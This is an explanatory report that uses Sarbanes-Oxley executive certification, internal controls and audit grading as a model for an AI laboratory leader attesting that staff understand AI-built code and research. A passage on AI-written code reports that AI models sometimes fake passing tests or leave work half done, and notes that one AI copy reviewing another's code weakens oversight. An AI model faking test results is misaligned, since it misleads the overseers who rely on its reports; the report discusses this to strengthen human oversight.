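# Sarbanes-Oxley executive certification as a precedent for attesting that staff understand AI-built systems

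## What executive certification is and why it is suggested for AI laboratories

Executive certification is a legal requirement that the people who run a company personally vouch for its published reports. In the United States, it comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law on corporate accounting and auditing. Each quarter, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company sign a statement about the accuracy of its latest report and the company's system for producing it. An officer who knowingly signs a false statement can go to prison.

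Several writers on AI now want something similar from AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. AI systems write most of these companies' software and do a growing part of their research, and it is unclear how much of this work any employee understands. One remedy would be an understanding attestation, a signed statement by the laboratory's leader that responsible staff understand specified AI-built systems. Nobody has much experience with such statements, but executives have been signing the financial version for more than twenty years.

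### Enron, WorldCom and the plea of ignorance

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, kept large debts and losses in partnerships that its accounts left out. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive until that August, told Congress in February 2002 that he was not an accountant and had believed the company was financially sound when he left. On June 25, 2002, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion over five quarters, mainly by recording running costs as long-term investments. Bernard Ebbers, who had run WorldCom until that spring, later told a jury that he had known nothing of the false entries and had left the books to his finance chief. Juries convicted both men, but only in 2005 (Ebbers) and 2006 (Skilling), after prosecutors persuaded them that each man knew more than he admitted.

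Harvey Pitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US securities markets, wanted to rule out that defense in advance. In mid-June 2002, before WorldCom's disclosure, the SEC proposed that chief executives and chief financial officers certify that they had read their company's reports, that the reports were true, and that they left out nothing important to a reasonable investor. President George W. Bush had called for this kind of personal vouching in March. Pitt said in a television interview that a chief executive should not be able to say "Gee, I didn't realize," or to plead that he was "flying at 50,000 feet" and missed the details. Having to sign gives an officer a reason to ask questions beforehand and makes it harder to claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for the accounts.

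Two days after WorldCom's disclosure, the SEC issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* under its existing power to investigate, so it needed no new law. The order covered companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Their chief executives and chief financial officers had to swear either to a prescribed text vouching for the company's recent reports or to a description of the facts that would make that text incorrect. They also had to say whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. The SEC estimated that this would take about 25 hours on average.

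On June 28, the SEC (2002) announced a first list of 945 companies and quoted Pitt, who spoke of "an unprecedented step" and said that officers would have to swear they had "left nothing important out." The list the SEC (2002) posted a month later had 947 names. In its answers to companies' questions, the SEC told officers not to change the form, and warned that if they left a report off the list of covered reports, even by accident, they might be counted among those who had declined to vouch.

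The first deadline, August 14, applied to 691 of the companies; the rest had later filing dates or had dropped off the list. According to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002), the SEC found that 16 had failed to vouch adequately for their accounts. These included WorldCom, Enron, the cable company Adelphia and the telephone company Qwest, which was already correcting its results. About 98% of the companies gave the oath, and many of the exceptions had accounting problems that the public already knew about, so the order revealed little new bad news at first. It may still have made officers check their books more carefully before they swore, but the number of refusals doesn't measure that effect.

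### What the Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 25, 2002, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President Bush signed it on July 30. The act turned a one-time oath by the largest companies into a routine duty for public companies generally. Three of its sections matter most.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They vouch for the contents to the best of their knowledge, and for the procedures that bring them the information.

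Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger public companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, which is known as auditor attestation.

Section 906 requires officers to sign a further statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was willful.

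The accounting terms in these provisions can be illustrated with a furniture maker that may count a sale only once the furniture has left the warehouse. Before any sale enters the books, a clerk matches the invoice to a signed shipping slip. That check is an internal control, a process meant to give reasonable assurance that the company's records and reports are reliable. The outside audit is a yearly examination of the books by an accounting firm from outside the company, which pulls a sample of invoices, asks for the slips, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

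Now suppose the clerk left in March and nobody took over the matching. The sales figure could include several million dollars of undelivered orders without anyone noticing. The company has a material weakness, a control flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could reasonably be missed, even if every invoice since March happens to be genuine. If last year's published sales turn out to have included furniture still in the warehouse, the company has to publish corrected accounts, which is called a restatement. Officers who certify are responsible for both the sales figure and the controls used to check it.

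### AI-written code and the people responsible for it

The latest figures on AI-written code come from a document that securities law already governs, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI laboratory Anthropic filed with the SEC on November 2, 2026, ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that, according to the filing, Claude, the company's own AI model, wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, and models can be wordy, but it is a fair measure of how much there is to read. If a colleague could review one engineer's daily output in an hour in 2024, reviewing a day's output with the same care would now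 take more than a full working week.

Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production software rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One engineer there had not written a line of code in five months. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites public statements that AI writes 75% of new code at Google and 80% at OpenAI. By the start of 2026, some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

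AI systems are taking on research work as well as coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "delegating a growing share of AI development" to AI systems. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development tasks and took part in more than 90% of the work, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026). The AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This definition matters for anyone drafting an attestation because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all of this without understanding what the AI produced.

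Some researchers say this is how they now work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that when models drive the research, the people involved are losing both "the ability and the will" to own it properly. Selsam added, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who says that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, whereas people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

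This testimony comes from only three people, one of them pseudonymous, so we can't infer from it how common the habit is. Selsam was also writing mainly about a different danger, that models will come to look safe when they are not, and said that AI had sped up coding far more than the design and interpretation of experiments. We lack better evidence from inside the laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of productivity and of how often people step in to correct AI agents, but no leading laboratory publishes a measure of whether staff understand the output.

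Outsiders can measure review in open-source AI software, where the review of each change is public. The same researchers compared early 2024 with the first half of 2026 in such projects. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no detected AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed held at about 80%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half or more, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, and the same number of comments would mean fewer per line. Habits in open projects may also differ from those in a laboratory. Still, the pattern is awkward for anyone who relies on sign-offs, because approvals continued at much the same rate while the visible scrutiny per line fell.

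AI models sometimes leave work half done or fake a passing test, and they can faithfully carry out an instruction that the researcher got wrong. A person who knows the system has a chance of catching such errors. Missing one can be serious in AI research, because a flaw in the training software can end up in the trained model, where it may be undetectable and where removing it means training again. Programmers stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce decades ago without harming their software, but a compiler follows a published specification and makes the same translation each time. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems too strong, since good tests justify some confidence in code nobody has read, though they justify less when the same AI wrote the tests.

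Anthropic told investors in its November filing that it does not expect to be able to safely have Claude design and build successive generations of leading models entirely on its own, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, Europa Press reported. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, as at any other listed company. These will cover the company's reports and the controls behind them, but not whether an engineer can explain the training code.

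### Who has drawn the comparison

Most people who cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a model for AI want executives to certify what their companies say about their products. The fullest proposal is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint from February 2026. It argues that AI companies report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for release with no outside check and no personal liability for misstatements. The proposal would carry over the Act's personal certification, independent audit, oversight body and internal controls. It would also bar companies from shifting blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

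Other sources borrow less from Sarbanes-Oxley. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, drew on financial auditing in its 2024 report on AI accountability, chiefly for its structure, in which management certifies claims about its controls and figures and an auditor then reviews those claims. An opinion piece in Accounting Today argues that AI now relies on self-certification and that the accounting profession should not wait for another Enron before offering its tools. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, covers a problem within the existing law. Finance departments use AI to produce accounting entries, which officers then certify under a section whose drafters assumed that a person had done the work.

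Bodkin and colleagues come closest to the question of staff understanding. They list Sarbanes-Oxley beside the rules for nuclear reactor operators and pharmaceutical manufacturers, as regimes that "certify knowledge and people." That description fits reactor operators, who sit examinations, better than it fits Sarbanes-Oxley, under which nobody examines the accountants. Bodkin and colleagues say the parallel with AI is limited, because those regimes deal with engineered systems whose principles are well understood, and advanced AI is not such a system. They propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, and its force comes from the auditors' grade. An attestation that staff understand AI-built systems would combine the subject of this audit with the personal signature in the February preprint.

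Sarbanes-Oxley certification is difficult to apply to staff understanding, which is harder to verify than a financial report. A Sarbanes-Oxley officer vouches for a report and the controls that produced it, both of which leave records that others can check. An auditor can compare the sales figure with shipping records, and the company can publish a correction if the figure is wrong. Someone attesting that staff understand a system vouches for what other people know. Their understanding may be partial, fades over time, and is lost to the company when they resign. AI agents may also rewrite the system a week after the attestation is signed. Accounting rules define what counts as revenue, but no comparable rules define what counts as understanding a training system.

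The Act also addressed a somewhat different problem. At WorldCom, employees in the accounting department had made the false entries, and the company's internal auditors found them. A chief executive who had to sign would have had a reason to find out what these employees knew. When one AI model has written the code and another has reviewed it, there may be no employee who understands it. Requiring a leader's signature could still push staff to study the system, but study takes time, and saving time is much of the reason for handing the work to AI.

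Executives of large companies rely on other people's work when they sign financial reports, and Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this by making them answer for the company's internal controls as well as its figures. The head of an AI laboratory could likewise vouch for a process that tests whether staff understand a system. That is a weaker claim than saying that staff do understand it, but it would be easier for an outsider to check.

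## Wording the statement: what the officers sign

The certification that officers sign under Section 302 is about a page long and has five numbered paragraphs. Congress listed its contents in the act, and the SEC turned them into a standard text. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) amended the text that officers had been signing since August 2002, producing the present version. SEC Rule 13a-14 requires each of the two officers to sign a separate copy, and Rule 13a-15 requires the company to maintain and evaluate the controls that the certification describes.

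### What each clause claims

Some clauses are about the report and others are about what the officers have done, so different facts would make them false.

| What the officer states | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| I have reviewed this report | Fact | The officer signed without going through it |
| Based on my knowledge, it has no material misstatement or misleading omission | Belief | The officer knew of one |
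| Based on my knowledge, it fairly presents the company's finances | Belief | The officer knew that the overall picture was materially wrong |
| We are responsible for the controls | Duty | Very little, since the law gives officers this duty anyway |
| We designed the controls, or had others design them under our supervision | Completed procedure | Nobody designed them, or the officers did not supervise |
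| We evaluated the disclosure controls and gave our conclusions in the report | Completed procedure | No evaluation took place, or the report leaves out the conclusions |
| We disclosed any change that materially affected internal control, or probably will | Completed procedure | The report leaves out such a change |
| We told the auditors and audit committee of serious weaknesses and of fraud by people with a significant control role | Completed procedure | The officers kept something back |

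At the furniture maker, nobody has matched invoices to shipping slips since the clerk left in March. Suppose the chief executive doesn't know this, and the next report overstates sales by several million dollars. The report is wrong, but the chief executive's statement that it is accurate "based on my knowledge" is true. The statements about controls may also be true, if the officers had a sensible system designed, evaluated it and reported what they found, and the evaluation missed the gap. Now suppose instead that every invoice since March is genuine but nobody carried out the evaluation. The certification is then false even though the sales figure is right, because the officers certified that they had evaluated the controls.

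Officers certify that they evaluated the disclosure controls and gave their conclusions, not that the controls work. The conclusions go in the body of the report, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.307 (Item 307) Disclosure controls and procedures* (2025). An officer who finds a serious weakness, or even concludes that the controls failed, can still sign truthfully, provided the report is candid about it.

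The officers' private disclosures to the auditors and the audit committee go further than what the company publishes. Officers must report material weaknesses and also less serious flaws, called significant deficiencies, if either are reasonably likely to harm the company's financial reporting. They must also report any fraud, however small, by managers or by other employees with a significant role in internal control, presumably because someone who commits even a small fraud cannot be trusted to run the checks. Officers make these disclosures "based on our most recent evaluation", which suggests that they answer only for what they had found, although read literally, the clause on fraud would be false if any fraud had gone undiscovered.

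### Knowledge and inquiry

Congress attached the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge" only to the two clauses about the report's contents. The act gives no reason, but it is probably that no chief executive of a large company can check every figure in its report, so without the qualifier officers would be guaranteeing other people's work. Reviewing the report, supervising the design of controls and speaking to the auditors are things the officers do themselves, so they should know whether they have done them.

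A knowledge qualifier on its own would reward officers for staying ignorant. The SEC's draft rule of June 14, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), did little to prevent this. It would not have required officers to make separate inquiries about things they did not know, although their existing duties to inquire would have continued. The SEC did expect officers to ask about anything in the report that they did not understand, and it asked the public whether to add a duty of inquiry.

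Section 302 has no express duty of inquiry either. Instead, officers must state that they have controls designed to bring material information to them and have evaluated those controls. An officer who arranges not to hear bad news may be able to truthfully call the report accurate to the best of their knowledge, but will have trouble truthfully stating that the controls were designed to bring them that news.

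On June 6, a New York Stock Exchange committee had recommended a stricter wording, which the SEC described in its draft. The chief executive would certify that the company had procedures for verifying its information and had carried them out. After assessing how good the procedures were and how diligently staff had followed them, the chief executive would also certify having "no reasonable cause to believe" that the information was inaccurate or incomplete. An officer who had ignored warning signs could not truthfully sign this, even if the officer did not know of an error.

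### Why fair presentation asks for more than following the rules

Accountants already used the phrase "fairly present" in their audit opinions, usually followed by "in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles", the US accounting rules. Congress left out the reference to those rules. When it first put Section 302 into effect, the SEC (August 2002) concluded that Congress had intended a broader standard, under which the financial information as a whole must be materially accurate and complete. The company must choose suitable accounting policies, apply them properly, and make disclosures that are informative and reflect what actually happened. If following the accounting rules would still mislead investors, the company must add whatever disclosure would correct the misleading impression.

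The SEC cited several cases in support, including one it had brought that May against Edison Schools, which ran public schools under contract. Edison's reported revenue included money that school districts spent on costs such as teachers' pay and that never reached the company. The SEC found that Edison had failed to explain this properly to investors, but did not find that it broke the accounting rules.

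The same problem could arise with an attestation that staff understand a system. A laboratory might define understanding as passing a certain test, and every engineer might pass it by memorizing the answers. A leader could then truthfully attest that staff met the definition, but not that the result gave a fair picture of what they understood. Attesting to both is more useful to the reader but riskier for the signer, because people can reasonably disagree about what is fair.

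### Controls over non-financial information

The certification covers two overlapping sets of controls. Internal control over financial reporting consists of accounting safeguards, such as having a clerk match invoices. Disclosure controls are the procedures a company uses to record, process and report on time everything that securities law requires it to disclose. They include getting this information to top officers in time for them to decide what to publish.

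Congress wrote only of "internal controls" in Section 302. The SEC introduced disclosure controls in August 2002 because it believed Congress also wanted officers to certify that reports contained the required non-financial information. Disclosure controls should pick up developments and risks in the company's business, which for some companies would mean assessing operational and regulatory risks. The SEC later gave the example of a rule that two people must sign each check. The rule is part of internal control because it protects the company's assets, but a company could reasonably leave it out of its disclosure controls.

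This definition would already have some effect at a publicly traded AI laboratory. If staff understood so little of its AI-built systems that securities law required the laboratory to warn investors, its disclosure controls should bring that to the chief executive's attention. An officer who had no way of hearing about the problem would have difficulty signing the certification, although the certification would not show how well staff understood the systems. The duty would also apply early, because eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures* now gives newly listed companies a grace period for internal control over financial reporting, but not for disclosure controls.

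### The SEC's draft and the text Congress imposed

The SEC tried to write a certification in plain English in its June draft. Six weeks later, Congress prescribed a different one that included more about controls.

| Subject | SEC draft, June 2002 | Section 302, July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | I have read the report | The officer has reviewed the report |
| Accuracy | To my knowledge, it is true in all important respects | To the officer's knowledge, it has no untrue statement of a material fact |
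| Completeness | It has everything I know of and believe important to a reasonable investor | To the officer's knowledge, it omits no material fact needed to keep it from misleading |
| Finances | No separate statement | To the officer's knowledge, it fairly presents the company's condition and results |
| Controls | I have reviewed the results of the yearly evaluation (annual reports only) | The officers are responsible for the controls, designed them, evaluated them within the past 90 days, and reported their conclusions and any significant changes |
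| Weaknesses and fraud | No statement | The officers told the auditors and the audit committee |

The draft was easier to read, but its plain words needed a legal definition. Information counted as "important to a reasonable investor" only if it would probably significantly alter the total mix of information and leaving it out would make the report misleading. The SEC took this definition from two Supreme Court decisions on what makes a fact material. Congress used the language of the existing antifraud rules, as the SEC pointed out on August 2 when it listed the differences between the two versions. Officers and their lawyers could therefore look to decades of rulings on what the words meant. People drafting an attestation of understanding will not have such rulings for the word "understand".

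The larger difference is that the SEC's draft would have let officers delegate the evaluation of controls and read the results once a year, while Congress made them answer for the evaluation itself. Congress also gave the SEC only 30 days to issue the rules. The SEC had received 102 letters about its draft, but most of their suggestions no longer mattered because the act prescribed the statement's form.

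The SEC made some changes of its own in August 2002, adding cash flows to the fair presentation clause and introducing disclosure controls. Officers originally had to state that they had "designed" the controls, which few chief executives do personally. Since 2003 the SEC has allowed them to state instead that they caused others to design the controls under their supervision.

### Why every certification reads the same

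Officers can change almost nothing in the text. The SEC ruled in August 2002 that they may not change the wording "in any respect", even if the change seems inconsequential, and the 2003 rule requires the certification "exactly as set forth". They fill in their name, the report, the company and the date, and sign. They cannot have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney. The main exception in 2003 let officers leave out certain references to internal control over financial reporting until their company had to comply with the new rules on it.

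The SEC estimated in 2002 that about 13,200 companies were subject to its reporting requirements. Officers at all of them had to sign the same text every quarter, so identical wording is not by itself evidence of carelessness. An officer who spent a week questioning the finance department would file the same page as one who signed between meetings. The SEC expected certification to take a company about five extra hours per report, but the signed statement does not record how long anyone spent.

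An officer with doubts can't write a reservation into the Section 302 certification, although the SEC's one-time order of June 2002 allowed one. The officer has to get the report corrected or refuse to sign.

The fixed text prevents one kind of evasion that appeared where companies could choose their own words. When reporting their conclusions about disclosure controls, some companies wrote that there was "no assurance" the controls would work in all circumstances. The SEC says its staff asked these companies to make clear that the controls were designed to give reasonable assurance and, if true, to state that they were effective at that level.

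### The Section 906 statement and the Section 404 report

The second statement, required by Section 906, a federal criminal provision, is much shorter. It covers only compliance with securities law and fair presentation. It has no knowledge qualifier and does not mention controls. The officer's knowledge matters only for the penalties.

The practical rules are looser too. The two officers may sign a single joint statement, and the SEC requires a statement only with reports that contain financial statements. The exhibit rule prescribes the text of the Section 302 certification but not of this statement. At first, some companies sent the statement to the SEC as private correspondence. Since August 2003, companies have had to attach it to the report, where the public can read it.

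Management publishes its yearly assessment under Section 404(a) as a report. The SEC prescribed the report's contents but left the wording to the company. Management must acknowledge its responsibility for the controls, name the framework it used, and state whether the controls were effective at the end of the financial year. It cannot say only that it has seen nothing to suggest they were ineffective. It must also disclose any material weakness it has found, and if there is even one, it cannot conclude that the controls are effective.

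The Section 404 report is therefore the only one of the three documents in which management must give a verdict on the controls, and that requires an agreed standard. The SEC requires a recognized framework from a body that consulted the public widely. The framework must be unbiased, relevant and complete enough for its purpose, and it must allow reasonably consistent measurement. The usual choice is the framework that COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, published in 1992. The rule does not prescribe a method of evaluation, but by 2012 it provided that an evaluation following the SEC's own guidance would satisfy it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

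### Choices for anyone drafting a similar statement

The drafter of an understanding attestation has to decide whether the leader vouches for an outcome or a process. "Our staff understand this system" vouches for an outcome. "We tested whether our staff understand it, and report the results here" vouches for a process, and a leader could sign it honestly even after a bad result. But a laboratory could also run an easy test and sign it truthfully. The Section 404 report addresses this problem by adding a verdict, an outside framework, and a rule about which failures rule out a favorable verdict. No framework for judging whether staff understand AI-built systems has comparable standing yet, so a verdict would for now rest on the laboratory's own criteria.

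A knowledge qualifier would be riskier here than in finance. A chief financial officer routinely sees the accounts, but the head of a laboratory may not know whether a particular team can explain its training code. A leader who had never asked could truthfully sign "to my knowledge, our staff understand it". If the statement keeps the qualifier, it also needs a clause on how the leader finds out. The stock exchange committee's "no reasonable cause to believe" is an alternative, but signers would probably resist it because others could later dispute what the signers should have noticed.

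Fixed text makes statements comparable and stops companies from hedging, but readers learn nothing from it about a particular company. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, officers sign a certification with fixed wording, and the company writes its conclusions about the controls in its own words. This division seems sensible. But text that is fixed too early may need to be changed. The SEC had to amend its certification within ten months, even though most of the terms came from established law.

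The interval between statements was the most contested choice. The SEC had proposed a full evaluation of internal control over financial reporting every quarter. Of the 25 commenters who addressed this, 21 opposed it, and many expected substantial costs with no added benefit to investors. The SEC chose a full evaluation once a year, with a quarterly check for changes that had materially affected these controls or were reasonably likely to. It kept the quarterly evaluation of disclosure controls, but let management focus on known weaknesses and changes since the last evaluation.

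Under the 2002 text, officers could evaluate disclosure controls at any point in the 90 days before filing. Since 2003, the SEC has required their conclusions to describe the controls as they stood on the last day of the reporting period. A date matters even more for an attestation of understanding, because AI agents can rewrite a system within days. Testing staff on every system each quarter could be very expensive, but a laboratory could test them fully once a year and again whenever a system had changed substantially.

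## Building the evidence beneath the signature

A furniture maker with sales of $300 million a quarter may send out tens of thousands of invoices, and its chief executive will probably read none of them. When signing, the chief executive relies on other employees, who work out where the accounts could go badly wrong, test the controls at those points and pass their findings upward. They do most of this testing for the yearly assessment under Section 404, and officers use the same work for the certifications they sign each quarter.

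### Finding where a large error could arise

Management first chooses a framework for judging its controls. Most US companies use the COSO framework, which was revised in 2013 and has five components. The control environment covers the standards and competence of the people in charge. Risk assessment means looking for what could go wrong, and control activities are the checks themselves, such as a clerk matching invoices to shipping slips. The other two are information and communication, and monitoring, which means making sure the checks still happen. All five must work together, so a company can't make up for dishonest managers by adding checks on invoices.

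COSO designed the framework to cover a company's operations and legal compliance as well as its accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) treats control over the accounts as one part of internal control. It gives arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as examples of how accounts go wrong.

Testing every control would cost too much, so the company looks for the ones that guard against a large error. The usual method appears in *AS 2201*, an auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to oversee auditors. The standard doesn't bind management, but companies tend to work similarly because the auditor will examine the result. The auditor starts with the published accounts, picks out the figures that could contain a material misstatement,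 and asks "what could go wrong?" with each. The auditor focuses on figures that are large, involve complex transactions, or are open to fraud, and can ignore a branch office that is too small to distort the group's accounts.

Each figure implies more than one thing. A sales figure implies that the recorded sales took place, and the clerk checks this by matching each invoice to a shipping slip, because an invoice for furniture still in the warehouse won't have one. The figure also implies that no sales are missing. Because the clerk starts from the invoices, this check won't find a delivery that nobody invoiced. To catch that error, someone has to start from the shipping slips and look for the invoices.

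A laboratory could likewise concentrate on the systems where a misunderstanding would do the most damage, such as its training code, and leave out minor internal tools.

### Documenting and testing the controls

For each control it selects, the company writes down who performs it, how often, using which records, and what error it should stop. It then tests the design by asking whether the control would work if competent people followed it as written. If a clerk is instructed to compare customer names but not quantities, the design is faulty however diligent the clerk is. The company also tests operation by checking whether people follow the instructions.

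Auditors often check the design with a walkthrough. They follow one sale from the order to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff, and at each important step they ask employees what the procedure requires. The PCAOB encourages them to also ask how the process handles other types of transaction. Of all the parts of a financial audit, the walkthrough most resembles an examination of what staff understand, but the questions are about the company's procedures, and auditors don't grade the employees.

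The tests of a control, from weakest evidence to strongest, are asking someone whether it works, watching the person perform it, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. The PCAOB does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective. By this standard, a laboratory that asked its engineers whether they understood the training code, and recorded that they said yes, would have very little to support an attestation.

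Auditors have to test a control directly because an accurate sales figure does not prove that the control behind it works. A clean record may affect how much testing they do. Similarly, the fact that a training system runs well is weak evidence that anyone understands it.

### Sub-certifications and the disclosure committee

Tests show only whether selected controls worked on selected occasions, so many companies also ask lower managers to sign sub-certifications. The controller of the furniture maker's office division might state that the division's figures are complete, that its controls operated during the quarter and that the controller knows of no fraud, listing any exceptions. Divisional controllers may in turn collect signatures from the managers below them. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications, but they let the top officers question people closer to the facts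 and keep a record of having asked.

The SEC recommended in August 2002 that companies also set up a disclosure committee. It suggested including the chief accounting officer, the general counsel, the head of risk management and the head of investor relations. A typical committee reads the draft report, reviews the exceptions in the sub-certifications, and decides what the company must disclose. An exception that seems minor to a divisional controller may seem important to a lawyer who knows of a related customer dispute. The committee briefs the chief executive and chief financial officer before they sign.

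### Grading the flaws

Staff who test hundreds of controls will find some that failed. A control doesn't have to work every time to count as effective, so the company has to judge how serious each failure is.

| Grade | Meaning | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or catch misstatements in time | Management, if the auditor notices it |
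| Significant deficiency | A flaw less severe than a material weakness but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | The auditors and the audit committee, and management |
| Material weakness | A flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught | All of these and, through the annual report, the public |

The SEC and the PCAOB define a material weakness in almost identical words. Under the PCAOB's standard, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has happened. Evaluators do not have to express that possibility as a percentage.

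Suppose the furniture maker has hired a new clerk to match invoices to shipping slips. Its accountants have set materiality, the size of error that would matter to investors, at $10 million. The matching covers all $300 million of quarterly sales. An internal auditor picks 25 of the quarter's invoices at random and finds 2 that the clerk never matched.

Failure rate: 2 ÷ 25 = 8%

Crude exposure: 8% × $300 million = $24 million

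The $24 million is a rough estimate of the sales that entered the books without the check. It is more than twice the materiality threshold, so the flaw looks like a material weakness. The flaw would still look like one if the internal auditor traced both invoices and found that the furniture had shipped, because the company could later record a sale that hadn't shipped.

The PCAOB does not prescribe this calculation. In its standard, it directs auditors to consider the total value of transactions exposed to the flaw, which could be the whole $300 million, and notes that small misstatements are often more likely than large ones. Multiplying that total by the failure rate is one way to estimate a plausible amount, but the result is imprecise. With 2 failures in 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 1% to 26%, or $3 million to $78 million of unchecked sales if the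 invoices are of similar size. Even a clean sample would leave doubt, because a clerk who missed 11% of invoices would still produce 25 clean ones about one time in twenty. However, most of the unchecked invoices may be correct, since missing a check does not itself make an invoice wrong.

Now suppose a finance manager compares each month's recorded sales with the warehouse's shipping records and investigates any difference above $500,000. Differences too small to investigate could add up to at most $1.5 million in a quarter and $6 million in a year, which is below materiality. Accountants call this monthly comparison a compensating control. If tests show it works, the clerk's lapses probably amount to only a significant deficiency, or an ordinary deficiency if they don't merit the audit committee's attention.

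A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A review by a manager who ignored every difference below $15 million would not lower the grade. A comparison that took the warehouse figure from the invoicing software would not lower it either, since a false invoice would raise both numbers. The same problem arises when one copy of an AI model reviews code that another copy wrote, since both may make the same mistake.

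Several minor flaws that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness. Some events are warning signs in themselves, including any fraud by senior management, a restatement to correct a material error, and a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed.

Management first judges how severe a weakness is, and it has a reason to prefer a lower grade because it must publish only material weaknesses. Some companies have kept quiet about material weaknesses until a restatement exposed them.

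### The outside auditor's separate tests

Auditor attestation adds a second judgment to management's. The auditor uses the same framework as management but selects and tests controls independently. Management must confirm in writing that it did not use the auditor's procedures as part of the basis for its own assessment. Without that rule, each side could base its conclusion on the other's work.

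The PCAOB lets auditors use some of the company's own testing, depending on how competent and objective the testers are. Internal auditors usually qualify more easily than people whose own department is under review. Auditors should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent, and they have to do more of the testing themselves as the risk rises. They vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

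An auditor who finds a material weakness must give an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls were not effective, unless restrictions on the work prevent any opinion. If management left the weakness out of its assessment, the auditor must say so in the report and describe the weakness. Auditors have to plan their work to detect material weaknesses but need not search for lesser flaws, so they should not issue a report stating that they found no lesser flaws. Readers might take such a report as assurance that none exist.

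Before giving an opinion, the auditor also obtains a signed letter in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and states that it has disclosed every deficiency it found, any material fraud, and any fraud by senior managers. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. PCAOB amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change only one paragraph on planning and add one at the end of the standard, so the rules on testing and grading remain the same.

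### Which companies are exempt

Many public companies never get this second judgment. The main exemption depends on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A company is exempt if its float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can also be exempt for up to five years, unless their float or borrowing grows too large.

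The SEC has proposed exempting many more companies. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), published in May, would raise the threshold for auditor attestation to a public float of $2 billion in two consecutive years. About 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt. These companies are mostly small and together account for 6.5% of the total public float. The proposal would also exempt every newly listed company for at least five years, whatever its size.

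The five-year exemption would matter most for AI laboratories. Under the present rules, a laboratory that listed with several billion dollars of revenue and a large float might need an auditor's opinion on its controls as early as its second annual report. Under the proposal, its officers would certify and its management would assess the controls for five years before the law required an outside auditor's opinion.

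The SEC argues that attestation is costly, especially for smaller companies, and that lower costs would encourage companies to list. It accepts that investors would lose some assurance, since auditors sometimes find a weakness that management missed or rated as less serious than it was. Management would still have to assess the controls. Auditors would still have to learn how the controls work as part of the ordinary audit and report any serious flaws they came across to management and the audit committee. A company could choose to pay for an attestation.

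Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a July letter that the proposal turns a temporary allowance for young companies into a permanent default. Georgiev also questioned whether Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies by redefining size categories. The proposal was still pending in the autumn of 2026. It affects an understanding attestation only indirectly, but a drafter who borrows the officers' signature from Sarbanes-Oxley should not assume that an auditor's opinion always comes with it.

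### Staff competence as a reported weakness

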